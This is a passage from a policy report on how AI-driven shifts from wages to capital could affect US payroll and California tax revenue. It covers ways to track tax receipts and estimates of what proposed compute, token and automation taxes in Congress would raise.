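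In the rapid automation scenario, taxable pay is 8 percent lower, although total revenue ends the decade 3.3 percent above the baseline. If pay fell to that level by 2031, Social Security's combined reserves would run out around the start of 2033, more than a year early. In the shift to capital scenario, they would run out a few months early. Shared growth would delay depletion only until about 2035. These dates are rough projections from the trustees' figures and assume that benefits don't change before the reserves run out.

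Lower wages do eventually reduce Social Security's costs. Dynan and colleagues point out that people who spend years out of work earn fewer credits and receive smaller benefits when they retire. But most displaced workers are decades from retirement, and the reserves have less than ten years left.

Social Security loses less revenue when high earners lose pay than when lower earners lose the same total, because it taxes each worker's pay only up to a ceiling. When the lawyer in the earlier example loses her $400,000 job, Social Security loses about $23,000 a year. When eight clerks lose the same total amount, it loses about $50,000. Medicare has no ceiling and loses $12,000 to $13,000 in either case. Wenger expects AI to affect highly paid workers most, which would protect Social Security to some extent but not Medicare.

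Even without AI, the trustees' reserve depletion dates depend on a fairly optimistic wage forecast. The trustees project that Social Security's income apart from interest will rise from 4.4 percent of GDP in 2026 to about 4.8 percent in 2035, while staying close to 13 percent of taxable pay. Both projections hold only if taxable pay rises from about 34 percent of GDP to 36 or 37 percent. CBO expects wages to stay nearly flat as a share of GDP. If taxable pay only kept pace with GDP, the combined reserves would run out about a year sooner than the trustees project. An analyst who applies an AI scenario to the trustees' figures should check whether the scenario measures lost pay from the trustees' baseline or from CBO's.

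#### Transfers from general revenue

Congress could prevent the benefit cuts by moving money from the general fund into the trust funds. It did something similar in 2011 and 2012, when it cut the payroll tax and reimbursed Social Security for the lost revenue. In 2026 Social Security's costs exceed its non-interest income by about 0.9 percent of GDP, or $290 billion. If taxable pay were 8 percent lower, the gap would be about $110 billion wider.

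The extra revenue in the rapid automation scenario would be enough to cover the revenue that the trust funds lose because of AI, but not their existing shortfall. At 2026 levels, payroll tax falls by about $150 billion and other taxes rise by about $315 billion, so Congress could replace all the lost payroll tax and have about $165 billion left. If wages fell without faster economic growth, there would be no such surplus, and Congress would have to replace the lost payroll tax by borrowing, raising taxes or making cuts elsewhere.

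Dynan and colleagues raise a political objection to replacing payroll tax with general revenue on a large scale. Many people see Social Security and Medicare as benefits that workers earned through their contributions, which has helped protect the programs from cuts. Financing them like other spending would weaken the link between contributions and benefits. A transfer that only replaced payroll tax lost to AI would weaken it less, though the transfer would grow each year if wages kept falling behind.

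A transfer would move money from one federal account to another. It wouldn't increase the deficit in CBO's baseline, because CBO already assumes that the programs will pay full benefits after their reserves run out. A forecaster who adds the transfer to CBO's deficit therefore counts the same benefits twice. However, payroll tax revenue lost to AI does increase the deficit unless other taxes make up for it.

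## Tracking receipts and correcting the projection

A projection to 2036 can start to go wrong within months, and tax receipts are among the first figures to show it. The Treasury reports collections every business day, while statistics on how income divides between wages and profits come out quarterly and are revised for years.

| Series | How often | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
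| Withheld income and payroll tax | Every business day from the Treasury, with a monthly summary from CBO | Changes in total pay, within weeks | Whether salaries or stock pay changed |
| Estimated and final payments by individuals | Daily, but mostly around deadlines in January, April, June and September | Gains, business profits and other income without withholding | Which of these changed, or when the income arose |
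| Corporate tax | Daily, but mostly in April, June, September and December | Profits after deductions | Profits that deductions and past losses shelter |
| Wages as a share of GDP | Quarterly from the Commerce Department | The shift from wages to capital itself | Small changes, until later revisions |
| Employment by occupation | Monthly from a household survey, in more detail once a year | Whether jobs that AI can do are disappearing | Why they are disappearing |

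Withheld tax is the most useful early series for federal revenue, because it makes up about two-thirds of receipts and follows pay closely. Forecasters should compare it with the projection for the same month, since growth from a year earlier can look impressive and mean little. California's withholding in March 2026 was 12 percent higher than a year before but only 1 percent above projections, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy & Taxes Blog*. (The office is the state legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser.)

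Estimated payments are harder to interpret because deadlines move. California's State Controller's Office reported that estimated payments in October 2025 were 72.4 percent above projections, but the total included delayed filings from Los Angeles.

California's corporate receipts can mislead for a different reason. They include an optional tax that partnerships and similar businesses pay for their owners, who then get a credit against their personal income tax. In September 2026, corporate receipts were 49.1 percent above forecast, according to *California Revenue Beats Forecast by $2.9 Billion as Nine New Unicorns Emerge* (2026), a release from the governor's office. That excess could reflect AI profits, the optional tax, or both. The State of California's *Revenue Estimates*, part of the governor's May 2026 budget revision, put corporate receipts through April nearly $2.8 billion above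 forecast with the optional tax and $53 million below without it.

The wage share is the only series in the table that measures the shift to capital directly. Its early estimates rely on an employer survey that misses most stock pay and irregular bonuses. The Commerce Department later replaces the survey data with fuller payroll records, so a quarter's figure can change by several tenths of a point after publication. Occupational data may record job losses but miss some of the gains. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* warns that standard sources can struggle to capture jobs that new technologies create.

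### Stock pay and capital gains in California

California is the best place to see how AI has affected receipts so far. Many AI companies and their employees are there, and the state taxes capital gains at the same rates as wages.

Large technology companies pay employees partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that arrive in installments. Each installment counts as ordinary pay at its value on the day it arrives, and the employer usually sells some of the shares to cover the tax. If an engineer receives 100 shares when the price is $200, she has $20,000 of taxable pay. At $300, she has $30,000, and the state collects at least 50 percent more tax on the shares even though she didn't get a raise.

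Stock pay at ten large technology companies now produces about $14 billion a year of California's income tax withholding, or 13 percent of the total, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes*. In 2023 the office put the share at 6 percent. Stock pay also accounts for nearly 40 percent of the growth in withholding so far in 2026.

Withholding on everything except this stock pay may also depend on the stock market. In late 2025, it was growing about 8 percent a year, although employment in the state was flat and total pay was up only about 2 percent. The Legislative Analyst's Office could not identify the source of this growth but suspected an indirect link to share prices, because withholding had fallen by nearly $3 billion during a market slump in the last quarter of 2022, while jobs and wages held steady. Growth in withholding is therefore weak evidence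 that AI has not affected ordinary wages.

Federal withholding has the same problem on a smaller scale. Taxes on stock pay at Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon came to nearly $60 billion last year, according to The Information, which is less than 2 percent of what employers withhold for the Treasury. But Alphabet alone expected these taxes to double to $30 billion this year for its own employees. If all of that increase went to the Treasury, federal withholding would rise by about 0.4 percent.

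Capital gains matter more than stock pay. Californians realized an estimated $287 billion of gains in 2025, more than twice the $131 billion of 2023 and $64 billion more than the state had expected in January. If the state collects 11 cents on each dollar, those gains yield about $32 billion. Gains and stock pay together then supply roughly 30 percent of an income tax of about $150 billion. (That total follows from the Legislative Analyst's Office's figures, since stock pay is 13 percent of withholding and withholding is about 70 percent of the tax.)

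In May 2026, California raised its revenue forecast for three fiscal years by $16.8 billion while leaving its economic forecast almost unchanged. Capital gains and related income account for $13.5 billion of the increase, and stock pay accounts for $2.2 billion. Revenue from capital also diverged from the wider economy in Washington State in June. *Slower economic activity reduces the revenue forecast, but the budget outlook improves* (Makings, 2026) reports that a weaker economy cut expected revenue for 2025–27 by $427 million, but that capital gains tax still improved the budget outlook.

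### California's outlook after the fall in AI shares

The Legislative Analyst's Office warned in May that revenue from the AI boom was hiding a structural deficit, a gap between spending and revenue that would remain in an ordinary year (Webster, 2026, *California's AI revenue windfall masks structural deficits*). The office had by then raised its revenue forecast to $25 billion above the governor's January figures, after April income tax payments grew nearly 50 percent in a year. It advised the state to prepare for revenue to be tens of billions of dollars lower within one or two years. The state constitution also requires about 50 cents of new spending, mostly on schools, for each extra dollar of revenue, so only about half of the windfall was available to reduce the deficit.

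The Legislative Analyst's Office published its latest full outlook, *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), on November 18. In it, the office writes that the AI boom appears to be "losing steam" and that the stock market appears to be in a speculative bubble. The main forecast is a deficit of $2 billion in 2027–28 and $15 billion the following year (Yu, 2026, *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*). If the market instead peaked at the end of 2026 and crashed during 2027, the 2028–29 deficit would be $35 billion, more than the state's reserves and borrowing capacity could cover.

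AI shares were falling when the outlook was published. LAist's *California budget analyst warns stock market crash poses risk of ballooning deficit* (2026) linked the analyst's warning to a slide in Nvidia's shares. The S&P 500 fell almost 9 percent and the Nasdaq 10 percent in the week to November 20, according to the state budget newsletter *Taxes $7.7 billion ahead of forecast since April* (Sisney, 2026). Both had regained about half of their losses by November 24. On December 7, the S&P 500 was at about 7,200, roughly 7 percent below its level two months earlier.

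That fall alone does not imply a shortfall. The state's May forecast assumed an S&P 500 of 7,013 in the second quarter of 2026 and slower growth afterward, so the index was probably close to the level assumed in the budget. The state estimated that a drop of more than 20 percent, sustained through the end of 2026, could cost it $15 billion to $20 billion over the three budget years even without a recession.

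California's income tax growth lags the Nasdaq by about ten months, according to the Pacific Research Institute's *Stock Market Volatility Is a Growing Threat to California's Upcoming Budget*. Much of the effect of November's fall might therefore not appear until about September 2027. Tax on stock pay responds sooner, because employers calculate it from the share price on the day employees receive the shares.

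In November, income taxes were $2.2 billion above projections. Sisney (2026), in *IPO helps state income taxes soar in November*, cites the Legislative Analyst's Office's estimate that roughly $1 billion came from withholding on Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. A forecaster should leave that $1 billion out of any trend.

Sisney is more optimistic than the Legislative Analyst's Office. Tax revenue had run about $1.1 billion a month ahead of budget since April, and if that continued through June 2028, revenue over three fiscal years would be about $30 billion above the June budget's projections. The office expects revenue to be about $11 billion above them. The office lowered its forecast to protect the state against a market fall.

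So far, that caution has made the office's forecasts too low. In January 2026, CapRadio's *California's budget projections rely heavily on a continued AI boom* (2026) put the office's forecast about $36 billion below the governor's, but by May the office's forecast was $25 billion above the governor's. A cautious figure is sensible for deciding how much to spend, but an estimate of the most likely revenue should add back the amount subtracted for caution.

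### How far forecasts missed after earlier booms

Gains are more volatile than share prices. Suppose investors bought shares at $60 and the price is now $100, so each share they sell produces a $40 gain. If the price falls 20 percent to $80, the gain falls by half, to $20. If the lower price also leads them to sell a quarter fewer shares, total gains fall by 62.5 percent. Californians' realized gains fell by about the same percentage between 2021, when they reached a record $349 billion, and 2023. Forecasting the tax requires predicting the share price and when owners will sell, and estimating what they paid.

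After the dot-com boom, California's tax revenue from stock options and capital gains fell from almost $17 billion in 2000 to $4.6 billion, according to Reason's *Taxing Problem*. The state had spent billions in unexpected revenue during the boom, although its budget staff warned that it might end.

Federal forecasters also overestimated revenue. In January 2001, CBO projected about $2.24 trillion for fiscal 2002, but the Treasury collected $1.85 trillion, 17 percent less. The gap was due partly to new tax cuts, but more to a weaker economy and the collapse of market-related income. Americans' realized capital gains fell from about $644 billion in 2000 to $269 billion in 2002. A 17 percent miss today would be more than $900 billion, several times the loss from a five-point fall in the labor share in the worked example.

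California's revenue projection was wrong again in 2022. The budget expected a modest drop in revenue, but the actual drop was much larger, according to Sisney's *From big surpluses to projected deficits*. Income tax collections fell 25 percent in 2022–23, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Updated "Big Three" Revenue Outlook*. In a March 2026 review of past downturns, the office found that small, short ones did little lasting damage, while major ones cut income tax revenue by 30 percent for three years. For a tax that raises $150 billion a year, that would be a loss of about $45 billion a year.

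The state's largest recent error was instead an underestimate. In 2020 it planned for a $54 billion budget problem caused by the pandemic, but by November its three largest taxes were running 22 percent ahead of the budget. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *From Pandemic to AI Boom* (2026) explains that unemployment had peaked at 16 percent, but the job losses were mostly among people earning less than $20 an hour. Employment among people earning more than $60 an hour had already recovered, and share prices had risen. If AI displaces mainly well-paid professionals, a much smaller rise in unemployment could reduce revenue more.

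IPOs also make the forecast harder. In May the state did not account for IPOs by SpaceX, Anthropic or OpenAI because it did not know when they would happen or how much tax employees would owe. The Next Web reports that employees had already sold shares privately before the IPOs, so the state had received some of the tax early. It also reports that the Legislative Analyst's Office expected revenue from SpaceX's IPO to be slower and less predictable than revenue from past IPOs, because it depends on when shareholders sell.

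### White-collar jobs and payroll receipts

The US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict, according to research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to employers not hiring people, rather than to layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent lower than usual in the year to June 2026. In the broader economy, the share hardly changed.

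AI may be only part of the cause. The researchers also point to higher interest rates and to companies reversing their heavy pandemic hiring. The decline began in 2023, before AI agents could do long tasks on their own, which suggests that at least the early part had other causes. The entry-level figures are better evidence of AI's effect because they compare industries that use it with the rest of the economy. However, the industries that adopted AI fastest may also have hired the most during the pandemic.

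Nobody appears to have measured an effect of AI on payroll tax receipts yet, and one of this size would be hard to detect. If each of the 1.5 million jobs paid $100,000 and the people who would have held them earned nothing, payroll tax would be about $23 billion, or 1.3 percent, lower. The loss including income tax would be about $43 billion, less than 1 percent of federal revenue. Many of those people have other jobs, so the true loss is smaller. Receipts apart from customs duties still exceeded CBO's projection in fiscal 2026.

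A forecaster shouldn't subtract the $43 billion from CBO's baseline, either. The 1.5 million missing jobs are measured against a pre-pandemic trend, but CBO starts from recent employment, so its projection already excludes most of them. The gap would reduce revenue below the baseline only if it grew faster than CBO expects.

### When to change scenarios

The four scenarios from earlier in this report differ greatly after ten years but much less after two:

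| Scenario after two years | Real GDP | Wages, share of GDP | Payroll tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little change | As in baseline | As in baseline | As in baseline |
| Shared growth | 1% higher | As in baseline | $18 billion higher |
| Shift to capital | 1% higher | 0.7 points lower | $12 billion lower |
| Rapid automation | 2% higher | 2.0 points lower | $50 billion lower |

*Changes are relative to CBO's baseline, with payroll tax at 2026 levels. The calculation spreads each change evenly, except that 70 percent of the fall in the labor share under rapid automation comes in the first five years.*

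Only the rapid automation scenario would be clear from two years of data. Between its last two winter baselines, CBO lowered its figure for the 2025 wage share by half a point, nearly as much as the shift-to-capital scenario would lower the share in two years. Distinguishing that scenario from the one with little change would probably take three or four years of data.

A workable rule is to change the main scenario only when several series agree:

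- **Little change to shared growth:** real GDP stays at least 1 percent above the baseline for a year, and wages keep their projected share of GDP.
- **Either of those to shift to capital:** wages are at least 1 point of GDP below the baseline after an annual revision, withheld tax without stock pay is growing more slowly than GDP, and real GDP is at or above the baseline.
- **Any of them to rapid automation:** the wage share falls by at least 1 point in a year, payroll tax is at least 2 percent below the baseline, and jobs that AI can do are disappearing faster than others, while real GDP is at or above the baseline.

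The thresholds are judgments, and a forecaster should reverse a change if the data stop supporting it. The GDP condition helps distinguish automation from a recession, which also reduces hiring and payroll tax. It uses real GDP because cheap AI could lower prices and hold down nominal GDP. If real GDP is also below the baseline, the forecaster should first treat the shortfall as a recession. That could miss mediocre AI that displaces workers but adds little output, so the forecaster would have reason to reconsider if the wage share kept falling after the economy recovered.

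A forecaster should not change scenarios because of capital gains alone. In California's forecast, capital gains fall from 8 percent of personal income in 2025 to 5 percent by 2031. At 5 percent, the 2025 gains would have been about $179 billion, so a forecaster could treat the other $108 billion, and the roughly $12 billion of tax on it, as temporary. If gains stayed near 8 percent through a major market fall, the forecaster would have a reason to raise the long-run share.

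A forecaster who would rather not switch scenarios all at once can assign probabilities to them and update those probabilities as receipts come in. Suppose she starts with 40 percent on little change, 20 percent on shared growth, 25 percent on shift to capital and 15 percent on rapid automation. Payroll tax then comes in well below the baseline, a result she considers four times as likely under rapid automation as under any of the other scenarios. The odds of rapid automation rise from 15:85 to 60:85, so its probability rises from 15 percent to 41 percent. Her probability-weighted projection for payroll tax after ten years drops from 1.2 percent below the baseline to 3.3 percent below.

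## Estimating what taxes on compute, tokens and automation would raise

If tax receipts from wages fall behind, Congress could try to make up the difference by taxing AI directly. A compute tax would apply to the computing power or hardware that companies use to train or run AI, a token tax to each unit of text or data that a model processes or produces for a user, and an automation tax to machines or software that replace workers. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026) lists many variants, including water fees for data centers. At the rates in current bills, none would come close to covering the $160 billion loss in the worked example. A 3 percent tax on AI sales would raise roughly $4 billion a year.

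### What the government would have to measure

| Tax | Who pays first | What the government measures | Easiest ways to pay less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tax on hardware | Buyers or importers of chips | The price of each chip | Install the chips abroad, or keep old ones longer |
| Compute tax on processing | Data center operators | Calculations performed | Make models more efficient, or run them abroad |
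| Electricity tax on data centers | Data center operators | Meter readings | Buy more efficient chips, or build abroad |
| Token tax | Companies that sell access to models | Tokens, or what customers pay for them | Run an open model privately, or sell AI as part of another product |
| Automation tax | Employers | Workers replaced, or spending on machines | Shrink the staff through attrition, or classify the machine as something else |

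The company that first pays the tax may pass the cost on to its customers. While data centers are scarce, AI companies already charge as much as customers will pay, so a new tax would come mostly out of their margins. Once companies can build enough capacity, competition pushes prices toward cost, and customers pay nearly all of the tax. Most of those customers use the AI to produce something else, so the cost of a token tax can spread across the economy, as Gordon and Patel note in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*. For example, a hospital that uses AI for billing would pay more and eventually charge its patients more.

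A tax on compute loses revenue as engineers make software more efficient. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) gives the example of a developer who finds a way to generate the same website code with half the compute. The tax falls by half, although the code is worth as much as before and replaces as much of a programmer's work.

Training is the easiest part to move abroad, because a finished model is a file that a company can copy back to the US. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* names Brazil and Mexico as the newest hotspots for data center investment. A tax on use is harder to avoid by moving, since it can apply to American customers wherever the servers are, but the government would still have to make foreign sellers register and pay. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that untaxed foreign models are a valid concern for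 a country that hosts the AI companies, as the US does. In the same simulation, a tax on robots loses nothing to other countries because robots are assumed to stay where they are, though in practice a manufacturer could build its next factory elsewhere.

Companies could reduce what they owe under any tax on AI sales by relabeling AI revenue as something else. Suppose a company sells a $30 office subscription in which the AI assistant accounts for $20 of the value. If the company tells the tax authority that the assistant accounts for only $5, a 3 percent tax falls from 60 cents to 15 cents. The company could also give the assistant away and raise the price of storage.

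An automation tax would be the best targeted of these taxes but the hardest to measure. In the worked example, $1.6 trillion of income moves from workers to owners and the government loses 10 cents on each dollar, so a perfectly measured tax of 10 cents per displaced dollar would recover the whole $160 billion. If the government could identify only a quarter of the displaced pay, it would recover $40 billion. Even a quarter may be optimistic, because a company that stops hiring has no replaced workers to report, and neither does a start-up that has used AI from its first day. The research on missing white-collar jobs found that employers were mostly not hiring, which a tax on layoffs would miss. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

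### Collecting a token tax through cloud companies

Irwin and colleagues describe in some detail how a tax on tokens could be collected. Suppose a customer in Greece buys $100 of tokens from an American developer, which runs its model on a cloud company's servers. With a 10 percent tax, the developer would owe Greece $10. The cloud company already records how much computing the developer uses and whether the developer is training a model or answering requests. Under the proposal, the cloud company would also check the developer's token count and report the tax due.

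The check has up to three stages. The cloud company first tries to verify the count without seeing how the model works. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on average use for that type of model, much as Norway taxes oil companies on a standard price. As a last resort, outside auditors inspect the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet worked out how to do the first two stages, so auditors today would have to start with the third, the most intrusive. Verification is difficult because a developer can split the same text into tokens in several ways, swap in a cheaper model, or use hidden "reasoning" tokens that the customer never sees.

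Much of this difficulty comes from counting tokens, which is mostly unnecessary if the tax is a percentage of the customer's bill, as Irwin and colleagues define theirs. An auditor can compare the developer's invoices with its customers' records, as with a sales tax. Counting tokens matters mainly when there is no bill, such as when a company offers a free chatbot or uses its own model to write software for itself.

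The choice between a percentage tax and a fixed charge per token also affects revenue over time. A charge of 10 cents per million tokens is 2 percent of a $5 price but 20 percent of a 50-cent price, so a fixed charge becomes a heavier tax as prices fall. A percentage tax avoids that, but its revenue falls with prices unless use grows enough to compensate. Irwin and colleagues argue that token tax revenue would hold steady as models become more efficient, which is true of a fixed charge. But revenue from the percentage tax they propose would shrink if competition led providers to pass the savings on to customers.

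The largest gap is private use. A bank can download an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to run, and install it on its own servers. The tax authority then has no sale to tax and no cloud company to keep records. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. Neither exists on the scale the tax would need, so a forecaster should assume that some large customers will leave the tax base, and more will as the rate rises.

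### Bills in Congress

| Proposal in 2026 | What it would tax | Use of the money | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Casar) | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is more | Grants to create jobs | Introduced August 6 |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act (Kelly) | AI use, digital advertising and AI companies' excess profits | Worker programs and unemployment benefits | Introduced September 24 |
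| Data Center Community Reinvestment Act (Salinas) | Data centers' electricity, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Public lands, housing, waste cleanup and infrastructure | Introduced in August |
| Data center proposal (Wyden) | Data center operators' gross receipts | Aid to displaced workers and affected communities | White paper in August, legislation in October |

None of these proposals appears to have an official revenue estimate. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

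The bill from Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs is the most specific proposal for taxing AI use. The House has referred it to the committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that the 2 and 3 percent rates apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less and rise with unemployment above that level. According to PRIA's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the bill measures unemployment with U-4, which includes people who have given up looking for work and usually runs two or three tenths of a point above the headline rate. CBO projected headline unemployment of 4.6 percent for 2026, which would put U-4 at about 4.8 or 4.9 percent, just below the level at which the tax rates start to rise. An ordinary recession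 unrelated to AI could therefore raise them.

The revenue part of the tax would usually apply. A company with $10 billion of AI sales would owe $300 million at 3 percent. To owe more than that at 2 percent, it would have to process tokens worth more than $15 billion, which could happen if it gave away a lot of AI or used a lot itself. The token part therefore mainly guards against relabeling. For open-weight models, Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes a tax on companies that deploy them to reduce workforce costs. That would close part of the private-use gap, but a call center that installed an open model and didn't replace 40 people who left could try to avoid the tax by saying it was improving service.

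Senator Mark Kelly's bill puts a price on computational processing but defines one unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data, as Bloomberg Tax columnist Leahey (2026) points out. That is about 10,000 characters of plain text. A 20-megabyte video clip would count as 2,000 units, while a one-page answer that took hours of computing and saved an engineering firm a month of work would count as one. The tax would therefore fall much more heavily on video than on the office work that supplies most of the wage tax base.

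Kelly's taxes would pay into a new AI Horizon Fund, which would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay that money over time. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reports that the bill would increase unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of lost wages for 26 weeks. The bill had no cosponsors when it was introduced, and Kelly's office did not immediately say how much the taxes would raise.

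A proposal from Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the tax-writing Senate Finance Committee, would tax data center operators and take away several existing tax breaks. *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* (Bramwell, 2026) covers the proposal together with a measure to help displaced workers.

Representative Andrea Salinas projects that her electricity tax would raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, that implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours, which matches Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate of what all US data centers used in 2023. The projection therefore seems to leave out growth in data centers since then, tax avoidance, and the bill's exemption for sites of 1 megawatt or less. The growth probably matters most, so $1.76 billion may well be too low.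 But raising $160 billion from the same amount of electricity would take a tax of 91 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly ten times what large users pay for power.

### A revenue estimate for a 3 percent tax

An estimate for a tax on AI sales can start from Anthropic's revenue, which was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $68 billion. If all the companies subject to the tax together sell about three times as much, their sales total about $200 billion a year.

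| Step | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| 3% of $200 billion | 6.0 |
| Customers buy 6% less AI because it costs more | −0.3 |
| A tenth of the remaining sales escape the tax | −0.6 |
| Lost corporate tax, at 21% | −1.1 |
| Net revenue | 4.0 |

*The calculation assumes that AI companies pass the whole tax on to customers and that customers buy about 2 percent less for each 1 percent increase in price.*

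The $200 billion is a round assumption, and the result is proportional to it. Customers' response to higher prices is a guess, because AI is too new and its prices have changed too fast for good estimates. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* also could not determine the rate that would raise the most revenue. At a rate of 3 percent, the guess hardly affects the result. If customers didn't respond at all, net revenue would be $4.3 billion.

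Corporate tax revenue falls because companies deduct the new tax from their profits as a business cost. The Joint Committee on Taxation makes a similar adjustment when it estimates a tax on a particular product. It usually subtracts between a fifth and a quarter of the revenue, reasoning that money going to the new tax is no longer available as wages or profits.

The government could collect more in the early years than the table suggests. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are unprofitable. If they paid the new tax out of their own margins, the government would keep the full $5.1 billion at first. It would lose the $1.1 billion later, when the companies used the resulting larger losses to reduce their income tax bills. A tax on sales also raises money in years when a growing AI company owes no income tax, which is an advantage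 if the concern is revenue over the next decade.

The net $4 billion is 2.5 percent of the $160 billion revenue loss. This comparison is somewhat unfair because it uses today's AI sales but a shift in income that has not happened yet. If the labor share did fall five points, AI companies would presumably be selling much more. If their sales equaled half of the $1.6 trillion that workers lost, or $800 billion, the tax would raise about $16 billion net, a tenth of the revenue loss. For a 3 percent tax to cover the whole revenue loss, AI sales would have to reach about $8 trillion, a quarter of GDP.

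The Casar bill would eventually increase the deficit slightly, because it would spend everything the tax collects and reduce corporate tax revenue. According to PRIA's summary, all of the receipts would go into a trust fund for the job grants. A projection that included the bill would add $5.1 billion of revenue, subtract $1.1 billion of lost corporate tax and, in time, add $5.1 billion of spending. If each job cost $80,000 a year, including the health coverage and paid leave that the bill requires, the money would support about 64,000 people, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people in one percentage point of unemployment.

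### Why a higher rate doesn't solve it

Gordon and Patel argue that a tax on AI cannot both curb its use and raise much money, because reducing use shrinks the tax base. The table extends the 3 percent estimate to higher rates to illustrate this conflict.

| Tax rate | Fall in taxed AI use | Net revenue | Share of the $160 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15% | $4 billion | 3% |
| 10% | 26% | $12 billion | 7% |
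| 25% | 42% | $23 billion | 14% |
| 50% | 60% | $32 billion | 20% |
| 100% | 78% | $36 billion | 22% |
| 200% | 90% | $32 billion | 20% |

*Each row uses the assumptions of the 3 percent estimate, including that a tenth of sales escape the tax. At high rates more would escape, so the lower rows are generous.*

Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his company would be willing to pay a 10 percent token tax. That rate would raise three times as much as a 3 percent tax, but still little compared with the lost tax revenue. A 100 percent tax, which would double the price of AI, would raise only slightly more than a 50 percent tax and cut taxed use by more than three-quarters.

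The tax would raise more if customers were less sensitive to price. But if they cut back just enough to keep their total spending on AI at $200 billion, tax included, the tax could raise no more than $200 billion at any rate, or $158 billion after subtracting the lost corporate tax. Reaching the $160 billion would require a much larger AI industry, or customers who buy almost as much at any price.

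By reducing AI use, the tax could preserve wages, which a forecaster might want to count, but it could also lower GDP. At a 3 percent rate, customers buy about $12 billion less AI. If that AI would have shifted $12 billion from pay to profit, the government keeps about $1.2 billion it would have lost. If the AI would instead have added $12 billion to GDP, the government loses about $2 billion. Conventional official estimates hold GDP fixed and leave out both effects, which is probably the right choice until someone can measure how much AI use replaces workers.

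A tax on AI can also aim to reduce harm. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) starts from the harms that AI can impose on others, such as pressure on local environments, the displacement of workers and the risks of rapid development. If a tax is meant to reduce those harms, a shrinking base is a sign of success, and Congress should set the rate by the size of the harm and not count on the revenue. Gordon and Patel worry about a "fiscal illusion" in which lawmakers believe a narrow AI tax has fixed a problem that, in Gordon and Patel's view, only broader taxes on capital income can fix. Patel returned to the options two months later with Aparna Mathur in Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026).

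### South Korea's smaller subsidy

No country has much experience with a tax on automation. The nearest case is South Korea, which decided in 2017 to reduce a tax credit for automation equipment. Companies could subtract 3 to 7 percent of their spending on this equipment from their corporate tax, depending on their size, and the government cut that rate by up to two percentage points. Journalists called this the world's first robot tax.

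For a large company whose tax credit fell from 3 to 1 percent, the cost of a $1 million robot after the credit rose about 2 percent, from $970,000 to $990,000, with the government still subsidizing the purchase. The change did not stop automation. In 2023, Korean factories had more robots per worker than those of any other country, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Whether companies bought slightly fewer robots than they otherwise would have is harder to determine, partly because Korea also raised its minimum wage by 16 percent in 2018, which gave employers a reason to buy more.

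The Korean approach avoids having to define a robot, because a company that wants a credit has to document its equipment. The government can then raise revenue by reducing the credit. Wyden's proposal and a bill by Senator Mark Warner would do something similar in the US by ending the immediate write-off for data centers. If companies bought $100 billion of servers and could deduct only 20 percent of the cost in the first year, they would owe up to $16.8 billion more that year. Most of the gain comes from collecting tax earlier, so in a ten-year projection it lasts only as long as spending on servers keeps growing.

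According to Leddy, Tax Foundation analysts object that neither proposal covers data centers abroad, so both could push investment overseas. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute also worries about driving data centers away, but he would still end all the industry's subsidies and expects companies to build without them. If he is right, ending subsidies is a safer source of revenue than a new excise tax, because the tax base would remain.

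### Why economists usually leave inputs untaxed

The standard argument against taxing AI as a business input comes from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees's 1971 paper *Optimal Taxation and Public Production*. They proved that a government should not tax business inputs if it can freely tax what households earn and buy and can also tax pure profits. A tax on inputs leads companies to produce more wastefully, and the government can raise the same money from final purchases without that waste.

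Suppose a company can do a job with $100 of AI or $108 of labor. A 10 percent tax on AI raises its cost to $110, so the company hires people instead. The government collects no AI tax on the job, which uses $8 more of resources than necessary. If the tax fell on consumers instead, the company would still choose AI.

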